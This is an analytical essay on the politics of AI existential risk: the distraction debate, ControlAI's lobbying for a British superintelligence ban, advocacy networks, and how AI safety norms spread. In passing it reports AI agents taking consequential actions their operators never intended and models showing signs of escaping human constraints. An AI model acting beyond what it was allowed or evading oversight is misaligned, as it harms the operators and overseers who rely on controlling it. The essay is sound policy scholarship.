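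Swoboda and colleagues found that critics had made this argument mostly in the press, so they wrote it out as two premises and a conclusion. They are not neutral, since co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, but their version makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives, who favour regulating themselves, dominate policy discussions. It lets companies steer public debate towards the future. It leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.
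2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They doubt every part of the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives had influence before anybody discussed extinction, and those in the tobacco and energy industries used theirs to play risks down. A company that frightened people about the future could also bring regulation on itself. Among politicians, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

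They also reject the second premise, because attention to AI need not be a fixed quantity. A frightening warning can make people more interested in every kind of AI harm.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this disagreement with three preregistered online experiments, run between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned them to read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

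Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In two of the experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points.

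One result suggests that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for multiple hypothesis tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, so it is hard to argue that the public was overlooking them.

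The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. They cannot show what years of coverage would do, or settle the stronger version of the argument, which is about institutions. People filling in a questionnaire can rate two dangers highly at once, but a committee that spends its afternoon on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the finding about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

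Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would give AI only one short burst of attention, and the evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe took officials' time away from other AI issues is mixed. Biden's order and the EU's AI Act covered both catastrophic risks and present harms, so the warnings did not push everything else out of the larger packages. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces on AI published up to October 2023 and found growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. But Britain's AI institute stopped working on bias when it turned to security, which was a real trade-off, whoever was responsible for it.

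A better test would compare the hearing hours, staff and bill sections devoted to each kind of harm before and after May 2023, in legislatures that heard the warnings and in others that mostly did not.

### Why ministers responded to the least popular message

Messages about extinction ranked last in both tests, yet Rishi Sunak called an international summit after company heads had warned him about it. This may be because the two audiences could take different actions. Test participants were considering signing a petition, which probably seemed an inadequate response to human extinction. A prime minister can call a summit and has staff who plan for unlikely disasters.

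The message tests also did not examine the effect of who delivers the message. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had recommended blander phrases for senior leaders, but these mattered less once a founder of the field and the heads of the leading companies were talking openly about extinction and ministers had tried ChatGPT.

Low public interest may even have helped. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. Experts then have more room to define the problem. In Sweden, academics wrote 31 of the 74 opinion pieces and politicians only 14. But officials can also easily drop an issue that voters rank low, as they did after 2023, because few people will punish them. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want campaigners to start with children and jobs, and to press for measures such as safety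 testing and independent audits that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that such a campaign could stall after winning only age limits for chatbots.

The most important reason is probably that a minister in 2023 could accept the extinction frame by hosting a meeting, while acting on harm to children or jobs would have meant regulating products already on sale. Neither message test showed the public an extinction warning paired with a remedy that would cost companies money, and Schiff and Schiff did not send legislators such a message. SB 1047 came closest to such a test. Legislators passed it, but the governor, who would have had to answer for its effects on California's AI companies, vetoed it.

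## Transnational advocacy networks and the campaign to ban superintelligence

When researchers tested messages on the public, the one about extinction ranked last. Legislators proved easier to persuade, at least in private meetings. Between December 2024 and May 2026, ControlAI, a small British non-profit, got 125 legislators to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction. In September a Labour MP introduced a bill the group had drafted to ban superintelligence in Britain, and by then ControlAI was also briefing legislators abroad. Keck and Sikkink's theory of transnational advocacy networks, which covers campaigns that work in several countries at once, fits the AI campaigners' methods better than it fits their network.

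### How advocacy networks work

In *Activists Beyond Borders*, Keck and Sikkink listed the people and groups that may belong to a transnational advocacy network: campaign groups, local movements, foundations, journalists, churches, trade unions, academics, and sympathetic officials in governments and international bodies. Members share values and a vocabulary, and constantly exchange information. Unlike members of an epistemic community, they need not be experts or agree on how to test evidence. By this definition, the AI network includes the researchers who first raised the alarm, the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving, ControlAI and several legislators. The company heads who signed the extinction statement fit less easily, because Keck and Sikkink were describing people who act mainly on principle.

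Such networks seldom have many votes or much money behind them, so they depend on persuasion and pressure. Keck and Sikkink described four tactics, and AI campaigners have used all of them:

- Information politics means finding usable facts and getting them quickly to people who can act on them. ControlAI's main activity, briefing legislators one at a time, is an example.
- Symbolic politics means using a story or image that makes sense of a distant issue. A proposed clause with the dull title "Last-resort powers in respect of data centres and AI models" became a "kill switch" in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.
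- Leverage politics means getting somebody powerful to press where the campaigners cannot. Fifteen former ministers were among the lawmakers who wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of a ban.
- Accountability politics means holding powerful people to what they have already said. In a January 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Lord Hunt reminded the House of Lords that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. "We should take him at his word," Hunt said.

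The theory's best-known idea is the "boomerang", in which activists whose own government ignores or represses them ask allies abroad to get foreign governments or international bodies to press it from outside. In the 1980s, for example, rubber tappers in the Brazilian Amazon had little influence over a road that threatened their forest. American environmentalists took their case to the Washington-based development bank paying for the road, and the bank held back money until Brazil dealt with the complaints. Keck and Sikkink expected this to work best against governments that want something from outsiders, such as loans or a good reputation.

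The political scientist Clifford Bob gave less weight to the networks' principles. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), he argued that many groups with serious grievances compete for the attention of a few large organisations, which choose causes that suit their own mandates, members and budgets. The Ogoni people of Nigeria, one of his cases, got little help abroad until their leaders stressed the damage done by Shell's oil production. The large organisations act as gatekeepers because smaller groups follow their lead. Charli Carpenter found them just as important in the campaign against killer robots, which grew into an international coalition soon after Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012.

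Some of the usual gatekeepers accepted catastrophic AI risk as an issue. The UN Secretary-General took it up soon after the extinction statement, while Amnesty International has concentrated on present harms such as police use of facial recognition. The AI campaigners could manage without Amnesty because they had wealthy donors. In Britain, well-known politicians largely filled the gatekeepers' role, since a cautious MP can see from a colleague's signature that signing is safe. One was Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords. Fortune (2026) describes her as leading the effort for ControlAI.

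### Briefing Parliament one member at a time

The most detailed account of ControlAI's campaign is an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both members of the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and the assessment recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. lgonza and the co-author declare these ties and invite criticism, but they are not neutral, and their figures are best treated as the campaign's own.

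ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff write specific policies, brief everyone with a part in the democratic process, and ask each person to take a public position. Lawmakers go through five steps: a cold approach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. The advocates Bliss studied had worked more quietly, building relationships with officials and placing sympathetic people in government.

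According to lgonza, ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. About three of its 9 to 15 employees worked on the British Parliament. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians they met who had not already supported the cause signed after a meeting. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI staff have elsewhere dated the first briefings to September 2024, which would make the campaign about twenty months long rather than sixteen.

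Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and some of the officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed had given similar advice about senior leaders. People did sign, and the wording helped. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so signatories do not have to assert the danger themselves. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks Britain to deliver on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Labour had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to carry out party policy.

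A success rate of nearly half is impressive, but politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, and it is unclear how many would have signed without a briefing. Emails from the public were much less effective. ControlAI's mailing list had more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced only five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails.

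The subject also came up more often in debates. On 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Later that month Hunt compared AI with embryo research, for which a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed rules in 1984. He argued that early regulation had given British science a competitive advantage and could do so again. In February, Berger asked ministers when they expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026).

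### From a kill switch to a ban

ControlAI's first attempt at legislation was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, and Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed it with other MPs on 18 March 2026. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Ministers would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

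Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored the amendment, from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

The British amendment defined superintelligence by the harm it could do. A system would qualify if it could compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The Sanders-Casar bill in the United States would also cover AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks. The British definition is less likely to catch a product already on sale, but a regulator would have trouble proving that a system met it before the system did any damage.

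Sobel's demands grew over these months. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025), he wanted the AI Security Institute to become the regulator of the most powerful systems, leaving specialised tools alone. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also have created powers to monitor and control AI systems. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered the British bill together with the American one, which Sanders and Casar had announced five days earlier.

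By then the government had accepted part of the campaigners' diagnosis. The day before Sobel's speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that in a series of incidents over the summer, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself had taken consequential actions their operators never intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He also cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

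Three days after the bill was introduced, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement with "a coalition of the willing". ControlAI published the letter. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

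The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) had already reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. On 11 September, the date of the letter, Lord Goldsmith, who had signed it, asked what discussions ministers were having with other governments about international regulation. The answer on 28 September, in *Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026), restated Britain's policy, also found in the 2023 white paper, of leaving most AI to existing regulators. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

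The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 private members' bills, which are introduced by individual members instead of the government. MPs usually get through only the first few on such a Friday, so they almost certainly never reached Sobel's, and a single objection is enough to stop a bill they have not debated. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had discussed the bill six days earlier. The outcome was predictable because private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

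Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had planned to use the November debate to ask for binding rules and for British leadership through the G20. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had reported that what seems to be the same debate would take place on 26 October. Backbench debates do not bind ministers. But on 30 November the prime minister warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). His government had rejected the campaign's bill less than three months earlier.

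### Comparison with eight other British campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was a good result, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety.

| Campaign and start | What people agreed to | Result | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | A statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
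| Zero Hour, 2020 | Support for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About a year | 3 to 5 |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Broad environmental principles | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3 to 5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | Letters against net zero policies | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | MPs only |
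| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, 2025 | A pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | 1 to 3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | A pledge for voters | 223,737 voters | About a year | Unknown |
| Results UK, 1986 | Membership of parliamentary groups | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6 to 8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 |

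They conclude that ControlAI ran one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns they found, but the numbers support a more modest claim. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, twice as many as Zero Hour, but Zero Hour had perhaps half as many people working on Parliament, so the two gained roughly the same number per person. The Big Ask gained about 118 a year. Among members of the Commons, ControlAI had about 46 signatories after sixteen months, while the People's Pledge had 87 after twelve.

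The paper responds that ControlAI had the hardest task. The Big Ask's 412 signatures were on an early day motion, a low-commitment way for MPs to show support. The People's Pledge signed up Boris Johnson within ten days, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. When ControlAI started, the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction was the American congressman Ted Lieu. This is a fair defence, though the ratings for novelty and difficulty are the paper's own, and a different choice of eight campaigns could have changed ControlAI's ranking.

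The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005 with the musician Thom Yorke, also got the law it wanted. The campaign persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and worked with more than 100 other organisations. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. ControlAI's campaign was nearly two years old in November 2026, and the government still opposed its bill. ControlAI had worked mostly through private meetings and had nothing like the Big Ask's public support, so ministers who want to refuse such a campaign have fewer angry voters to worry about. Greenpeace's 223,737 pledges led to only 10,315 emails to candidates, which shows that public support is not enough either.

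### What the signatures are worth

Technology companies, meanwhile, were meeting ministers, who have more power than backbenchers. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. The technology department alone held 314, and industry had nearly nine meetings there for every one with anyone else. Google and its DeepMind subsidiary had 37, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

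The comparison is uneven. ControlAI had chosen to approach Parliament, and MPs do not have to disclose their meetings. Ministers also meet companies routinely, and many of these meetings were probably about investment or public services. But the count does show whom ministers heard from most. A minister's refusal is usually enough to stop a proposal in Britain, which helps defenders of the established order, whom Alan Bloomfield called antipreneurs.

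Signatures are weak evidence of influence for other reasons too. An MP can sign in a minute and never raise the subject again. Support also fell as the request became more demanding. A statement asking for regulation had 125 politicians' signatures, but the letter asking for a ban had just over 70. The letter may have circulated only briefly, so the gap may overstate their reluctance. When the government's tone changed in September, Narayan attributed the change to rogue AI agents. Incidents like those might have alarmed ministers even if ControlAI had never held a meeting.

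The text that politicians adopted is better evidence of ControlAI's influence. An MP introduced a bill that the group had written, eleven MPs backed an amendment it had helped to draft, and Sobel cited its coalition of 125 parliamentarians when arguing for the ban. Without ControlAI, British legislators might well have debated the danger, but they probably would not have had a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026.

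### Other countries and the protesters

ControlAI has taken the same method abroad. According to lgonza, one staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, which led to several hearings on superintelligence and a new campaign for a ban. In the United States, slightly more than one full-time-equivalent employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. ControlAI has also briefed lawmakers in Germany. These meeting counts are better evidence that a small staff can copy the method than that it works. Bills followed in London and Washington within three weeks of each other. They had different authors, but campaigns could present each as proof that the other was not eccentric.

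Other campaigners work in the open. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests outside AI companies' offices and wants an international pause on training the most powerful models. In September 2025 two men went on hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Michaël Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's in London. The strikes were a traditional form of symbolic politics that made an abstract danger more concrete, but neither company stopped its work. ControlAI has also paid popular YouTube creators to make videos, an approach closer to the influencer campaigns in the United States.

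Protest can harm quieter campaigners if politicians treat them all alike, or help them by making their requests look moderate. In Britain the two kinds of campaigning overlap. The MP who opened a debate in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating chamber, thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). PauseAI had also organised a letter in August 2025 in which about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise on safety. Because Google had made the promise to governments, the letter fits Keck and Sikkink's description of accountability politics.

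### Why the boomerang hardly appears

When their own government will not listen, campaigners need a "boomerang", meaning foreign allies who put pressure on it from outside. ControlAI had no allies in Parliament when it started but still got more than 160 meetings, and American campaigners can go to Congress, the states and the courts even while the Trump administration is attacking them. Sikkink later observed that activists who can work at home usually do, and treat foreign allies as an extra, which describes AI campaigners well.

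Their request to Burnham differs from the boomerang pattern. The rubber tappers used foreigners to change what Brazil did, whereas British campaigners want to use Britain to change what other countries do, because most advanced AI comes from American and Chinese firms. A British ban alone would restrict Google DeepMind's London laboratories and few other frontier developers. Figueiredo reported that Sobel's bill was meant as a first step towards international rules, which are the campaign's larger aim. But Britain has little leverage over the United States or China, neither of which depends on it for loans.

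A true boomerang, in which activists blocked at home get foreign allies to pressure their government, would be most useful in China, where activists cannot openly campaign against state policy. But the network seems to have few members there. Any outside pressure on Chinese developers has come from rival governments acting in their own interests, such as the United States when it restricts chip exports, and not on behalf of Chinese campaigners.

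The network is also concentrated in rich countries, whereas the ones Keck and Sikkink studied often linked campaigners in rich countries with people in poorer ones. Those people's testimony gave the campaigns much of their authority, but nobody can yet testify to an AI catastrophe. The Nairobi law course that Bliss described reached beyond rich countries, but it mostly taught students the network's priorities and did not set out to learn theirs. The network's concentration in rich countries may matter for the treaty the campaigners want, since the G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, and lgonza mentions no briefings in any of them.

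## The norm life cycle and how far AI safety norms have come

The treaty that ControlAI and its allies want would need many governments to accept a new standard of behaviour. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink explained in 1998 how such standards spread. They defined a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as a civilised state, a responsible company or a considerate driver. People who break a norm meet disapproval and usually try to justify themselves, so there is evidence of a norm even where people ignore it. For example, a driver who speeds past a school and explains that he was rushing to hospital is admitting that he should have slowed down.

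AI companies sometimes make similar concessions. When about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking a promise on safety, the company insisted that it was keeping its commitments rather than denying that it owed anyone an account of its models.

### Three stages and a tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages, each with its own actors, motives and mechanism.

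| Stage | Who drives it | Why they act | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through an organisation | Empathy, altruism, belief in an idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organisations, advocacy networks | Legitimacy, reputation, esteem | Praise, criticism and imitation |
| Internalisation | Lawyers, professions, civil servants | Conformity | Habit and institutions |

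While a norm is emerging, a norm entrepreneur has to displace an accepted standard, and may have to behave improperly to do so. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences, and in 2025 two men went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. They can found one, as ControlAI's staff did, or use an established body such as the UN, whose other work then shapes the norms it promotes.

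In a cascade, governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over twenty states, and until then no country gave women the vote without a strong suffrage movement of its own. About 48 countries followed in the next twenty years, including some without such a movement. Their leaders wanted other governments and their own citizens to see the state as legitimate and respectable. Once people have internalised a norm, they stop debating it, which is why few people now debate whether women should vote.

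A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, which it rarely reaches before about a third of all states have adopted it. That is now about 65 of the UN's 193 members. Adoption by critical states counts for more. A state is critical if the norm would fail in its purpose without it, as a weapons ban might without the states that make the weapon, or if other governments respect its moral example. Not every critical state has to agree. For example, the ban on land mines spread quickly without the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink called these hypotheses tentative, and acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when one would.

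### Counting the states

Warnings about AI catastrophe have produced at least three candidate norms:

- Developers should test frontier models for catastrophic dangers and publish how they manage them. This is the testing norm.
- Humans should keep control of AI, above all in nuclear and military decisions. This is the human-control norm.
- Nobody should build superintelligence. This is the ban.

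Since 2023 governments have signed a series of joint documents on AI, which make it possible to measure support against the one-third rule.

| Document | Countries | Share of UN members | US signed | China signed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 14.5% | Yes | Yes | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | 14% | Yes | No | Severe risks and testing |
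| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 | About 31% | No | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90, counting a few organisations | About 45% | Yes | Yes | Sharing AI's benefits |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20, later 26 | 10%, later 13% | No | No | Compulsory testing, human control |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6, later 9 | 3%, later 5% | No | No | Testing, accountability, alerts |

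The Bletchley figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*, which also notes that every signatory attended the summit. Countries that did not attend had little chance to sign, so the 14.5 per cent reflects which countries Britain invited as much as it reflects world opinion.

A count of states is useful only when the states have accepted the same standard. The New Delhi declaration has enough signatories to pass the tipping point, but they mostly endorsed wider access to AI, which is not one of the three candidate norms. In the table, the documents with the most signatures tend to contain the least about catastrophe.

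The two documents from autumn 2026 come closest to the campaigners' concerns. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, helped to start the Call for Control. In an interview in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had issued his public warning the week before, and Støre was already in close contact with other leaders. This is persuasion at the emergence stage, and it worked quickly. Five days after the interview, Støre's name headed the full list of leaders in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

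The signatories wanted companies to accept independent evaluation and compulsory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The 20 countries included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore, so support extended beyond Europe. The number reached 26 within days, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

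Fewer governments signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call in November, but nine or ten companies also signed it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reproduces the Canadian government's list of state signatories, which consists of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of the nine had already signed the Call for Control, so at most 30 states had backed either document, which is under 16 per cent of the UN and less than half of the 65 that the one-third rule requires.

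### How promises about testing became law

The testing norm has gone furthest. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would test for them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

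In the Seoul ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. The list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not include China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

The EU then attached legal consequences to much the same practices. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also write a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on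 safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them.

In the United States, the norm has spread through state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Scott Wiener had dropped outside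 audits from his California bill after Governor Newsom's veto two years earlier.

States borrowed from one another, much as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect early in a cascade. New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble California's law. But all three states have Democratic governors, and the Trump administration has tried to stop such laws through the courts. Three of fifty states is also far short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point.

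Outside Europe and these American states, companies mostly test voluntarily. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva, observe that governments still apply most ethical and technical frameworks voluntarily. They count 44 signatories to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI. That is 23 per cent of UN membership, though the count probably includes all 27 EU members because the EU signed. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but has no testing regime for catastrophic dangers.

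The testing norm therefore seems to be late in the emergence stage, with some features of the later stages. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that most norms need a place in rules and organisations before they can cascade, because rules clarify what counts as a violation. The testing norm has such rules. Staff at several companies already routinely publish a safety report with each major model, which looks like the beginning of internalisation. However, governments have not widely adopted the norm.

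### What Trump and Xi agreed

Support for human control is much broader. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026. At their three-day summit in Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

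Ebner and colleagues would probably have predicted this outcome. They surveyed and interviewed experts and concluded that governments could soon cooperate on incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risk, because neither requires revealing sensitive details.

The two governments also used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American one announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump disliked the word "artificial", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to CBS News, the White House reported that Xi had agreed to the new term. The Chinese text still refers to AI.

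In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again asked for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump described an agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details.

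The most specific claim came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said after he returned that the two countries had agreed not to launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no written statement from either side that mentioned the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

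Bessent's wording seems not to cover smaller operations, and an officer who approves a computer's target list in a few seconds might count as "involved". In the same interview he insisted that American companies must keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips that week. The two governments are rivals who may both want to avoid an accidental war. That could lead them to keep the agreement even if neither cares about its reputation, but then prudence would explain their behaviour at least as well as a norm would.

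Chinese officials may also be taking loss of control more seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Party members learn from *Qiushi* which views are acceptable, so the essay may make it easier for Chinese experts to discuss the danger. It may also help China look more responsible than the United States, a motive that Finnemore and Sikkink associated with norm cascades.

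The wider record on military AI is less encouraging. At a conference in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries (32 per cent of UN members), including the United States but not China, endorsed a plan for the responsible use of AI by armed forces. At the next conference, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 countries (18 per cent of UN members) did so out of about 85 attending, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

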